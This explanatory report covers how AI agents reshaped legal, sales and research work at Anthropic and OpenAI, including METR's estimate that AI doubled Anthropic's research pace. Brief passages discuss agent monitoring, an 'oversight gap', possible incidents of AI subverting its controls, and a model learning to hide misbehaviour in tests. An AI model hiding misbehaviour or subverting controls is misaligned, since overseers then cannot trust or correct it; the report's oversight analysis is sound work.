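### Legal work that still ends with a lawyer

Anthropic's lawyers review marketing material before the company publishes it. In December 2025, Anthropic described how it had added a check by Claude before this review. A marketer pastes a draft blog post into a Slack tool, and Claude compares it with the legal team's past guidance. Claude flags problems, such as a doubtful statistic or a logo the company may not have the right to use, rates the risk of each and suggests fixes. The marketer then corrects the draft and submits it to a lawyer.

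The turnaround fell from two or three days to 24 hours. But turnaround includes the time a draft spends waiting, so the figure doesn't show how many hours the lawyers saved. Marketers now also do some of the checking that lawyers used to do.

Anthropic's lawyers use a similar process when an employee wants to take on outside work, such as a seat on a nonprofit's board. The employee fills in a form. Claude compares the answers with the company's conflict-of-interest policy, asks for any missing details and recommends a decision, which a lawyer approves or rejects.

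Nicole Diaz, a compliance lawyer at OpenAI with no coding experience, used Codex to build a system that sorts her email. Lee reported in DigitalToday in June 2026 that it searches her inbox at 5 p.m. each day for requests for advice, ranks them by risk, flags the serious ones for her and drafts replies from guidelines she has already written. It also records what employees ask about, which shows her where company policy is unclear. Her main complaint is that the drafts sound too much like a lawyer. Ranking a serious request as routine would be a worse fault, because she might then give it less attention.

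Mistakes in this work are often harder to detect than mistakes in code, which may cause a crash or a failed test. A contract with a missing clause still looks finished. Mark Pike, the Anthropic lawyer who helped build the marketing tool, warns that AI still makes things up and says lawyers should check its citations. OpenAI has published success rates for its researchers' agents, but Johnston and colleagues didn't measure how often Codex got legal or financial work right.

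### Coding by business staff

OpenAI found that engineering and coding made up more than a quarter of the output tokens Codex produced for the company's business staff. Their share of requests may be much smaller. For example, if an employee asks for nine messages of 300 tokens each and one script of 1,000 tokens, coding makes up 27% of the tokens but only 10% of the requests.

Johnston, the chief of staff of OpenAI's economics team, has no programming experience but used Codex to help her colleagues review about 500 applications for a research programme. The applications had arrived in a single spreadsheet, with several pages of text in some cells. Codex turned the spreadsheet into a website where reviewers could read each proposal, open its attachments and enter ratings, which the site copied back into the spreadsheet. Johnston said the team would otherwise have managed with the spreadsheet,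 so Codex made the review faster and more pleasant but wasn't essential.

Sales and marketing staff built tools for more routine work. Anthropic (2026) reported in January that Austin Lau, a marketer who had never written code, had cut the time to create an ad from 30 minutes to 30 seconds. Ken Claassen, who leads a sales team at OpenAI, has Codex find promising customers, assign them to salespeople and enrol them in email campaigns. He said he used to need an analyst and operations staff for this kind of work. At Anthropic, a sales manager has Claude score sales territories overnight, which used to take several teams hundreds of hours.

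### Why more tokens needn't mean more work

The median employee in a legal role at OpenAI generated 13 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, counting both ChatGPT and Codex. The increase was at least tenfold in every department, including 32-fold in customer support and more than 50-fold among researchers.

These figures measure how much text the models wrote. Suppose a lawyer used to ask ChatGPT about a clause and get a 300-word answer. Codex might write 3,600 words of plans, search commands and discarded drafts before giving the same answer, for a total of 3,900 words, or 13 times as many. The token count would be the same if Codex had read the whole contract and given a better answer.

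Johnston and colleagues set each department's November level to 1, so their chart doesn't show how much lawyers used AI to begin with. OpenAI's legal team is also small enough that one popular new skill could noticeably move the median. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Legal Chief Moves Nimbly When Copyright Backlash Hits* put it at roughly 90 lawyers.

Token counts also don't measure the strain on the person supervising the agents. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) reported that some heavy users say supervising several agents leaves them mentally exhausted. Saving time also doesn't always lead to more work getting done. Johnston and colleagues cite a field experiment in which office workers with an AI tool spent less time on email but showed little evidence of changing the number or mix of tasks they did.

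OpenAI's staff have no usage limits, so an employee can start an agent on a task worth almost nothing. A law firm that pays for its tokens has a reason to stop when they cost more than the answer is worth. The number of tokens used is therefore an even weaker measure of value at OpenAI than elsewhere.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*, objects that every figure comes from OpenAI. The company can probably count its own tokens accurately, but it chose which figures to publish and it sells the product. Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Plans AI Tools for Finance, Legal in Race With Anthropic* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced Codex tools for bankers, investors and salespeople on June 2, nine days before the period covered by the data ended, and said features for legal and corporate finance work would follow.

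Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI isn't a typical employer. They studied it because its staff know the models well, pay nothing to use them and have their managers' support, so the company may show how others will use agents once they have the same advantages. Ronnie Chatterji, a co-author and OpenAI's chief economist, said at the July event that it's always a question whether OpenAI offers a look into the future or is simply an unusual organization.

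Newer data show that other companies are at least moving in the same direction. OpenAI's *How enterprises put AI to work* reports that the number of weekly Codex users at its business customers has grown 108-fold in legal departments and 41-fold in recruiting since February. Growth that fast is possible only from a very low base. If one lawyer in 10,000 used Codex in February, a 108-fold increase would bring the share to about 1%.

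Other companies can copy OpenAI's training sessions and shared skills, but it is harder for them to match a workforce that chose to join an AI company, and most will have to pay for their tokens. Even after their staff have learned to use agents, these companies will probably use them less than OpenAI does, unless tokens become cheap enough that nobody needs to ration them.

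## How much AI has sped up research at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic published an automation index that tries to measure how much of its AI research and development Claude has taken over. In November, METR published an outside estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving and how much of that speedup was due to AI.

### The automation index

Anthropic sampled 20% of its employees in each week of July and gathered the tasks they had worked on, about 15,000 in total. It grouped these into 542 categories and used a Claude model to estimate how much of the work in each category AI was doing. Claude "leads" 26% of the work (level 4 on Epoch AI's scale), up from under 1% in February. None of the work was fully autonomous.

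The categories come from real tasks, so they include chores that an outsider might forget. But July can't represent the whole year, because a team that starts a large training run in October, for example, will have a different mix of tasks that month.

The rise from under 1% to 26% may exaggerate how suddenly the work changed, because the figure includes only work that Claude leads, not work it helps with. Suppose an engineer already gave Claude most of a job in February but had to split it into three parts first, and by summer no longer had to. That job now counts towards the 26%, though the change may save the engineer only half an hour. Going from doing a job entirely by hand to delegating it in parts would save far more time but wouldn't affect the 26%.

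Anthropic compared the Claude judge's ratings with those of its own staff. Claude's ratings exactly matched staff ratings in 59% of cases, while pairs of staff agreed with each other in only 35%. A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other without any special insight, by giving the most common rating. For example, if three engineers rate a category 3, 3 and 4, only one of the three possible pairs agrees (33%), but a judge that answers 3 matches two of the three engineers (67%).

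The comparison suggests that Claude is a reasonable substitute for asking staff, and probably more consistent than any single employee. But it doesn't show that the staff are right, because if everyone at Anthropic overestimates how much Claude does, a judge that agrees with them will too. The 35% also shows how unclear the levels are, since colleagues often can't agree whether AI does large parts of a job or most of it.

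Even random errors by the judge could inflate the headline figure. For example, if 80 of 100 equally large categories were truly at level 3 and 20 at level 4, a judge that put a tenth of each group at the other level would move 8 categories up and only 2 down. The index would then be 26% instead of the true 20%. Anthropic could rule this out by publishing how often the judge rated work higher than staff did, and how often lower.

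Anthropic also reported that about 30,000 agents were running at once inside the company, and that its monitoring blocked about one in 47,000 of their decisions. If each agent made one decision a minute, they would make 43.2 million a day, and the monitoring would block about 920. A rate this low could mean that the agents rarely do anything wrong, or that the monitoring misses much of what they do wrong.

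Safety accounted for about 6% of Anthropic's research computing, though outsiders haven't confirmed that figure. METR had planned to check how the company split its computing between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped the check partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

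### METR's access to Anthropic

METR studied the pace of Anthropic's progress from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. It took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

According to a METR summary quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the data METR could see included benchmark scores for unreleased models, historical figures on how efficiently Anthropic trains and runs its models, the computing power used for training, spending on agents, and staff numbers. METR also saw which employees Anthropic credited with particular advances. It interviewed about 15 key staff members, but the most sensitive topics were off limits, and Anthropic withheld a small amount of relevant information altogether.

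### Nearly two years of progress in one

METR's main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR's estimate of the speed-up depends partly on models that Anthropic hasn't released. Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.7 in the documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. The Indian Express gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and reports that their training runs finished between July and October.

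A reader of *Over eight months of progress in two*, a LessWrong post about Anthropic's Mythos model, suspected that scores on the index depend on model size. Training a larger class of model would then bring a one-time gain, after which scores would improve at the old rate. Mowshowitz thinks the public models alone could support that interpretation, but that the unreleased ones rule it out. Still, three models completed within a few months are limited evidence of a new trend.

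METR's result also depends on the method. Other choices of analysis gave results from 1.1, which would be hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for this lower number. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than other companies do, which could make the comparison misleading.

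The index mainly covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, and Anthropic's models are nearing the top scores on many of its benchmarks. The index can also miss improvements that matter inside the lab. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz notes that Model 2 scored only 1.5 points higher than its predecessor, about a month's progress, although Anthropic found it noticeably better for internal use. He guesses that Anthropic didn't give the model many general skills because it was meant only for the company's own staff.

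METR therefore treats the 1.9 as only one piece of evidence for its estimate of a doubling, with a range of 1.3 to 3, compared with March 2024 to October 2025. According to a German version of METR's summary in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, the estimate may be too high if Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, and too low if some growth rates have risen again recently.

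### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's progress has doubled, and 80% of the extra speed comes from AI, then AI alone would have made it 1.8 times as fast:

1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8

The same calculation gives 1.24 at the low end of METR's range and 2.6 at the high end. All of these figures are relative to Anthropic's recent past, when its engineers already had some help from AI, so a comparison with a lab that had no AI could give a larger number.

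METR's researchers had reason to expect little acceleration, because improvements tend to become harder to find and much of AI's past progress came from using more computing power for training. To double the pace, a lab would probably need much more of some other input. METR is confident that training compute didn't cause the speedup, because Anthropic's use of it grew no faster than before.

METR thinks factors besides AI probably played a large part in the acceleration when it began in late 2025, and that AI's share grew afterwards. The interviews and staff surveys are consistent with AI having caused a doubling, but they don't prove it. AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training.

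METR also looked for limits that would soon stop the acceleration and found no serious ones in algorithms, computing power or data for the next 12 months. But its understanding of the limits changed several times as Anthropic gave it more detail, and it isn't confident in this finding.

### What Anthropic removed from the report

METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could remove any non-public information without METR's agreement, and it removed most of the key evidence. The public version has a table of what METR saw but couldn't describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Outsiders can therefore read only one part of the case, the benchmark analysis.

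Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other labs go faster. The concern is reasonable, because a description of what doubled one lab's pace would be useful to its competitors, but the redactions leave Anthropic to decide how much the public may know about the risks of its own research.

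The missing evidence might not settle the question anyway, because much of it has several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to fit it together. Most of the METR staff on the project came to believe in a doubling, but some disagreement remained.

METR's change of mind makes its conclusion somewhat more credible. According to Mowshowitz, the team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But METR needs companies' permission to do such studies, and it acknowledges that it could lose access if it criticises redactions. One member of its team had also turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict of interest reviewed the member's work.

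### The early warning threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out when advances in AI call for stronger safety precautions. One early warning threshold concerns "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic set this threshold at AI making research twice as fast as it would otherwise be.

When Anthropic published the report, it acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. METR could also read a private version, in which Anthropic was less definite. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators.

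The estimate of 1.97 is too uncertain to show that the true figure was below 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models as of July 15 had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold, but agrees with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from those models was low. The two findings are compatible because an early warning threshold should be set well short of the danger, to give a company time to prepare. A company that waits until it is sure it has crossed the threshold loses that time.

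METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote in November that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stood relative to its policy.

### Why employees' estimates mislead

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than METR found. In the March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was about fourfold. By October, staff using the most capable internal model estimated in informal Slack polls that they were about 12 times as productive on average, The Indian Express reports. That was double the staff estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

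These answers may be consistent with METR's estimate because of Amdahl's law, which says that the overall gain from speeding up one part of a process is limited by the time the other parts take. If people's work takes up half the time between two models, making that work four times faster makes the whole process 1.6 times faster, and making it twelve times faster raises this only to about 1.85. The employees' estimates could therefore triple while the lab's pace rose by less than a fifth.

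The estimates may also be wrong about the individual. To answer the March question, a researcher had to imagine doing the same projects without AI, which becomes harder as memories of working by hand fade. One employee quoted in Anthropic's essay hadn't written any code for about five months. People may also remember the afternoon when Claude finished a week's work more vividly than the hours they spent correcting it. METR regards the Slack polls as very weak evidence, partly because staff put little effort into their answers.

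In May 2026, METR criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for similar reasons. Anthropic had used the survey in its February risk report to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR objected to the small sample of 16 employees, the way Anthropic framed the questions and the lack of detailed answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

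A sample of 16 can miss a fairly common opinion. Even if 17% of Anthropic's staff thought the model could do some job, there would still be about a 5% chance that a random sample of 16 included none of them:

0.83¹⁶ ≈ 0.05

METR agreed that the risk was very low but relied on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It also pointed out that Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it, which became the main issue in August.

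Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate the uplift using the eightfold rise in merged code rather than opinions. He assumed the new code was as good and concise as the old, and every standard economic model he tried gave an uplift of more than 2 from coding agents alone. Some of his METR colleagues disagree.

Suppose, as a simplification, that research output grows with the cube root of the amount of useful code. Eight times as much useful code then doubles output, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. But if half of the new code is worthless, useful code has grown only fourfold, and output rises by a factor of about 1.6. The estimate therefore depends heavily on Kwa's assumption about code quality.

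### METR's trials with developers

A controlled trial doesn't rely on opinions or on assumptions about the value of code. METR ran one in 2025 with 16 experienced developers, who brought real tasks from large open-source projects they had contributed to for years. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Most of the developers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

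IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* reports that the developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster. If "20% faster" means a fifth less time, they thought a task that would take 100 minutes by hand had taken 80 minutes with AI, when it had taken 119. They overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5.

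Correcting for an error of the same size would reduce the median in Anthropic's March poll from 4 to about 2.7. Nobody knows whether Anthropic's staff made a similar error, since they used a much stronger model and had more practice with agents. The slowdown is out of date for the same reason. But better models don't necessarily make people better at judging how much time they have saved.

METR later ran an agent by itself on a small set of the tasks. According to METR's *June–August 2025 progress report*, the agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed manual review. This may explain some of the developers' optimism, since someone who sees all the tests pass may feel the work is nearly done when much of the tidying up remains.

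METR's *February 2026 progress report* covers a newer trial, whose data suggest that later models do speed developers up. But METR considers the method unreliable because selection effects have made the tasks and people in the trial unrepresentative of ordinary work. For example, a developer might have two tasks: building a web page, which would take half as long with AI, and fixing an obscure database fault, which AI can't help with. If the developer refuses to risk having to build the page without AI, only the database fault enters the trial, and METR would measure no speed-up.

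This problem gets worse as AI improves, because fewer people will agree to work without it. A proper trial of how much agents help at Anthropic might require managers to take them away from some researchers for weeks, and the lab would lose much of that help during the trial.

### GovAI's proposed measures

In March 2026, researchers at GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, proposed 14 measures for tracking how AI changes AI research (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, 2026). Their paper covers how fast the work goes, whether safety research keeps up with capabilities research, and whether people can still oversee the process. They call the difference between the oversight a lab needs and the oversight it achieves the "oversight gap".

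Anthropic already reports some of the measures GovAI proposes, such as staff polls and the share of computing used for safety. The table applies several of the other proposals to what Anthropic has published.

| Proposed measure | What it could add at Anthropic |
| --- | --- |
| Randomised comparisons of people and AI | A measured gain to compare with the fourfold and twelvefold estimates |
| How researchers divide their time | Whether the hours saved on coding go to new experiments or to checking agents' work |
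| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | Whether the 26% of work that Claude leads includes the choices that matter most |
| Later reviews of how well oversight worked | How many errors got past both human and automated review |
| Incidents in which AI subverts its instructions or controls | How serious the worst cases were, which a rate of one in 47,000 can't show |
| Lists of what agents may do without permission | How much authority Anthropic has given its 30,000 agents |
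| Capital's share of research spending | Whether the lab is spending more on computing and relatively less on researchers |

Each measure can change for more than one reason. Capital's share would rise if agents replaced researchers, but also if Anthropic paid more for chips. Researchers might spend more time checking agents because the agents were making more mistakes, or because the lab had become more careful. Chan and colleagues recommend using the measures together. For example, if AI took on more high-stakes decisions while reviewers found more defects in its work, that would be a stronger warning than either change alone.

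Separate figures for safety and capabilities research would be especially useful. METR's twofold estimate concerns capabilities, and safety research may be harder to speed up because success is harder to measure. An agent can tell whether new code trains a model faster, but it's much harder to tell whether a model that stopped misbehaving in tests has improved or has learned to hide its misbehavior. Anthropic could ask staff on both kinds of team the same uplift question. Their answers would still be opinions, but if both groups overestimated to a similar degree, the difference could indicate which kind of research AI speeds up more.

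Some of the measures would reveal commercial secrets, so Chan and colleagues suggest giving those only to selected auditors or government officials, or combining figures from several companies before publishing them. They recommend that the confidential reports include how each company divides its computing power. Officials could then examine the kind of evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report, which also concerned computing power. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full METR report, but a regular system would also let officials compare one year with the next and one lab with another.

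## How teams and individual roles have changed

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about how Claude had changed their jobs. It also interviewed 53 of them and analysed 200,000 transcripts of Claude Code sessions from February and August 2025. Anthropic (2025) published the results in December. They cover topics that counts of code don't measure, such as whom people ask for help and which skills they fear losing.

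### How much staff relied on Claude in August 2025

On average, staff used Claude in 59% of their daily work and thought it made them 50% more productive. The first two rows of the table come from the survey and the others from the transcripts.

| Measure | Earlier | August 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of daily work using Claude | 28% (a year before) | 59% |
| Productivity gain, by staff's own estimate | 20% (a year before) | 50% |
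| Claude's longest run of actions without human input | 9.8 (February 2025) | 21.2 |
| Human messages per session | 6.2 (February 2025) | 4.1 |
| Sessions that involved designing or planning code | 1.0% (February 2025) | 9.9% |

The survey may have attracted people with strong views about Claude. About half the respondents answered posts in Slack channels, and the rest were 64 of the 207 people Anthropic messaged directly. Responses were not anonymous, and the figures for the year before depend on people's memory. The transcripts avoid these problems, but they show only that staff gave Claude longer tasks, not that staff got more done.

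Staff estimated that they wouldn't otherwise have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work. It included dashboards, documentation and experiments that would have taken too long by hand. This could account for much of the productivity gain. Suppose an employee used to produce 100 units of work and now produces 150, and the survey's percentages are shares of output. The extra work is then:

150 × 0.59 × 0.27 ≈ 24

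Nearly half of the additional 50 units would be work the employee used to skip, and output on everything else would have risen by only about 26%.

More than half of the staff said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work, though some took "fully" to mean no checking and others took it to mean light checking. They gave Claude tasks that were boring, unimportant or easy to check, and kept most design decisions for themselves. Some spent more time on a task with Claude than without it, because they had to understand and clean up code they hadn't written. One engineer didn't use Claude for tasks that took less than ten minutes, because explaining how the team's code worked would take too long.

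Use has grown a great deal since then. In March 2026, research staff estimated a fourfold gain, although that poll asked a narrower question. In Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* (2026), Fiona Fung said she didn't think she had seen anyone change the Claude Code team's code without Claude's help in the previous four months.

### Broader jobs and more supervision

Many engineers told Anthropic that they now worked outside their specialty. One who normally wrote server software built a complex user interface with Claude, which surprised the company's designers. Another said that a process of building, scheduling meetings and revising used to take a couple of weeks but now took a couple of hours, with colleagues giving feedback during the work. The security team used almost half of its Claude Code sessions to understand code, much of it unfamiliar. Anthropic's Alex Albert told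 Charter, a publication about work, that a member of the brand team had fixed bugs in Claude.ai, though an engineer still had to review the fixes.

People are worse at spotting mistakes in fields they don't know. A security engineer said one of Claude's solutions was "really smart in the dangerous way", the kind a talented but inexperienced engineer might propose. Someone without the security engineer's background might have accepted it. Some staff therefore preferred to use Claude for work they already understood, while others used it mainly to fill gaps in their knowledge.

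Staff also spent more time directing AI agents and reviewing their work. One estimated that over 70% of their work had become reviewing and revising code instead of writing it. Another expected to be accountable one day for the work of "1, 5, or 100 Claudes".

By June 2026, Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, was managing thousands or tens of thousands of agents on some days, according to comments reported by Fortune (2026). He said he had managed a few hundred on the morning of a talk. An eight-hour day divided equally among 10,000 agents would give each less than three seconds of his attention, so he must leave most of the supervision to other agents.

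### Fewer questions to colleagues

One employee in the 2025 study asked more questions than before but took 80–90% of them to Claude. Another relied on their team 80% less, but said the remaining 20% was crucial. But about half of those interviewed said they worked with colleagues as much as ever.

Mentoring suffered in some teams. One senior engineer was sad that junior colleagues asked questions less often, but accepted that they now got better answers and learned faster. Others liked not having to take up a colleague's time. But a senior engineer who answers a question also learns what a newcomer has misunderstood, and may correct a mistake the newcomer didn't know to ask about. Claude can correct such a mistake only if it shows up in the conversation.

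By 2026, members of the Claude Code team normally asked Claude first when they had a question. Engineers used to look for the person who wrote a piece of code, but if Claude wrote it, the engineer behind it may know little about it. Falling attendance at OpenAI's office hours suggests the same change happened there.

The sense of loss is stronger in the staff remarks that Anthropic published in June 2026. One employee described work as a "gift economy of small favors", in which helping a colleague with a script created a little debt and made the two more aware of each other. The employee wrote that Claude is faster and creates no debt, but that each request to it is "a lost bid for human collaboration".

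Another employee felt on good days that "nothing I do matters", because everything was automated and done better than they could do it. On bad days, everything broke and they realised they no longer knew what they had been doing. The bad days are the more serious problem for the company, because it most needs someone who understands the work when things break. Anthropic chose these remarks from internal discussions, so they don't show how common such feelings are.

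### The skills needed to check Claude

An engineer who tracks down a bug by hand reads a lot of unrelated code and documentation, and learns how the system works in the process. Claude often goes straight to the fault, so an engineer who uses it doesn't learn this. Anthropic calls this a "paradox of supervision" because people need coding skills to supervise Claude but may lose those skills by relying on it.

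Junior staff may never acquire the skills at all. A senior engineer in the study used Claude mostly when they already knew what the answer should look like, which they had learned by writing software "the hard way". They thought someone early in their career would need to make a deliberate effort to keep improving and not just accept the model's output. Some experienced engineers occasionally did a task without Claude to maintain their skills.

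Other staff weren't worried. One said Claude had sped up their learning by letting them test more ideas. Another admitted their skills were fading but thought they could recover them if necessary. A third rejected the idea of "getting rusty" because it assumes programmers will one day go back to working as they used to.

Several people compared the change to earlier ones in programming. Engineers once managed a computer's memory by hand, and most lost that skill when newer languages began managing it for them. But those languages handle memory reliably enough that programmers rarely have to check. Agents still make mistakes that someone has to notice, so the comparison will hold only when automated checks can catch nearly all of them.

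The study recorded fears of declining skills but didn't test whether anyone's skills had declined. Reviewing code may also depend more on understanding what can go wrong in a large system than on being able to write code quickly. Anthropic could check whether engineers are getting worse at review by giving them code with planted faults each year and counting how many they catch.

Staff were also divided over whether they enjoyed the new work. They said they would have disliked doing 44% of their Claude-assisted tasks themselves. One engineer, who had programmed for 25 years, called the change "the end of an era", while another realized that they loved what code let them make more than writing it.

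### OpenAI's ban on hand-written code

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how a small team at OpenAI began building a software product in late August 2025 under a rule that people couldn't write any of the code. In five months, Codex wrote about a million lines, including the tests, documentation and internal tools. Hundreds of OpenAI's staff used the product, and a few outsiders tested it.

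The team had three engineers at first and seven by the time Lopopolo wrote about it. They merged about 1,500 pull requests, an average of 3.5 per engineer per day. That implies about 430 days of engineers' work, or roughly four people working full time for five months:

1,500 / 3.5 ≈ 430

A million lines in 430 days is more than 2,300 lines per engineer per day, far more than anyone could read carefully, so the engineers had to find a way to trust code they hadn't read.

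Lopopolo estimates that the project took about a tenth of the time the team would have needed to write the code by hand, but no second team built the same product for comparison. People might also have built it with much less code, so the time saved on the product may be smaller than the time saved on the code. Lopopolo told Latent Space's *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires* that the team had divided the program into about 500 packages, which would normally be excessive for seven people, because each engineer ran so many agents that they would otherwise have got in each other's way. Codex also rewrote some small functions that a human team would have taken from existing software libraries.

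The engineers spent their days dividing goals into small pieces, describing each piece to Codex and checking the results. They also decided what to build next and turned users' complaints into requirements. When Codex failed, they identified the tool or information it lacked and had Codex add it.

For the first month and a half, Lopopolo worked with Codex at a tenth of the speed he could have managed by hand. Codex sometimes had to pass a task back to him, according to Tessl's *OpenAI's Framework for Shipping Code at 70 PRs/Week* (2026). Whenever it needed the same help twice, he built a tool to provide it.

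### What Codex needed to work alone

Engineers call the tools, instructions and checks around an agent its harness. Much of the OpenAI team's work on the harness was writing down what people would normally keep in their heads. If the engineers agreed on a design in Slack, Codex couldn't see the decision and might contradict it, so the team stored such decisions alongside the code. The Anthropic engineer who skipped Claude for ten-minute jobs had the same difficulty with unwritten context.

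The engineers first put all their guidance in one long file, but it left Codex less room to consider the task itself and soon went out of date. They replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that works like a table of contents, pointing to more detailed documents. An agent regularly looks for documents that no longer match the code and proposes corrections.

The team also let Codex check its changes by starting its own copy of the product, clicking through it, taking screenshots and reading performance data. Codex could then act on a request such as making the program start in under 800 milliseconds, because it could measure the startup time after each attempt. When the team moved to a newer model that was less likely to wait for long builds, the engineers spent a week reworking their tools so that Codex could build the whole program in under a minute.

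Automatic checks enforced the program's overall structure. Their error messages included instructions for fixing each violation, so the engineers didn't have to explain the fixes to Codex. As an example of how the rules grew, Lopopolo told Latent Space that when an alert revealed a network request with no time limit, he asked Codex to add one and to update the team's reliability guide to require one for every network request.

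By February 2026, Codex could reproduce a reported bug, record a video of it, fix it, record a video of the fix, respond to reviewers and merge the change from a single prompt. Some runs lasted more than six hours, often overnight. People no longer had to review changes before Codex merged them. In April, Lopopolo said most human review happened after the merge, on a sample of the code, though a person still had to approve a basic test of the product before each release.

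A commentary on Martin Fowler's software website, also called *Harness Engineering*, describes the ban on hand-typed code as a way to force the team to build such a system. It adds that a harness can capture only part of what experienced developers know. Lopopolo knew what kinds of rules large teams need because he had been responsible for the productivity of 350 engineers at another company. A team that had learned to program only by directing agents might not know which rules to write, so the worry about lost skills applies here too.

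### What went wrong

Codex copied patterns from the existing code, including bad ones, which then spread. The team used to spend every Friday cleaning up what the engineers called "AI slop". They eventually wrote down principles for the code and had agents search regularly for violations. Most of the resulting fixes take a person less than a minute to review.

At first, the agent writing the code accepted every comment from the reviewing agent, and some changes went back and forth without being finished. The team then allowed the coding agent to reject or postpone comments, and told the reviewer to favour merging and raise only important problems. This sped up merging but presumably let more small faults into the code.

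The engineers often lost track of their own product. Lopopolo was shocked to learn that a colleague had replaced part of the system through which Codex controlled the program, while he was using it. The team began holding a daily 45-minute meeting to share what had changed, which for seven engineers is more than five hours of combined working time a day.

Old habits also wasted time. When early users reported that the product was slow, one engineer spent an afternoon with Codex building an attractive tool to display the performance data. Codex could have read the data directly and found the answer in about five minutes.

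Lopopolo warns that the approach may not work elsewhere without similar investment. The team started with an empty codebase and built a desktop program, which doesn't have to meet the reliability standards of a large online service. He also doesn't know whether a program written entirely by agents will stay coherent over several years. People still had to do much of the work when a product idea was completely new or the code needed deep restructuring.

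### Assigning tasks to agents automatically

The next limit was the engineers' attention. Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock (2026) report in *Una especificación de código abierto para la orquestación de Codex* that most people could comfortably manage three to five Codex sessions at once. With more than that, they forgot which session was doing what and became less productive.

The team's solution was Symphony, a system that assigns an agent to every open task on the team's project board and restarts any agent that gets stuck. Engineers now review finished work instead of watching each session. The product manager and the designer can add feature requests themselves and get back a video of the feature working. Agents also add tasks when they find something worth improving, and people decide later which ones to pursue.

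On some OpenAI teams, merged pull requests rose sixfold in the first three weeks of using Symphony. Kotliarskyi and colleagues don't give an average for all the teams that tried it. They say that people began to start experiments more freely because each one took so little effort, so the additional changes may have been less valuable on average.

Weekly pull requests per engineer on Lopopolo's team rose about fourfold, from 17.5 to 70, if Tessl's later figure is right. The starting figure is based on Lopopolo's own article, which gives 3.5 per day, or 17.5 in a five-day week. Tessl reports a twentyfold increase because it gives the starting figure as 3.5 per week, which is almost certainly wrong.

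Engineers who used Symphony could no longer correct an agent during a task, and some results missed the point entirely. For ambiguous problems that needed judgment, they went back to working directly with Codex. Kotliarskyi and colleagues say these were usually the most interesting problems, and that engineers could now concentrate on one at a time.

### Team size, managers and job titles

Lopopolo's team grew from three people to seven while each engineer's output also rose. The new engineers made the team faster within two weeks, whereas new engineers usually slow a team down for months because others have to train them. They worked through Codex from the start, so they benefited from everything the others had written into the harness. Fung similarly reports that new engineers on the Claude Code team now contribute real code in their first week.

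Lopopolo used to spend 50–70% of his time producing code. By June 2026, he spent about 30% on difficult restructuring and new product ideas, 30% on talking to customers and 30% on scheduling and staffing.

Fung keeps the Claude Code team's hierarchy as flat as possible. New managers start as ordinary engineers and later support small groups. These groups choose their own routines and can swap members as priorities change. When Fung joined, the team wrote a six-month plan that was out of date by the third month. The team now plans less in advance and builds prototypes for colleagues to try.

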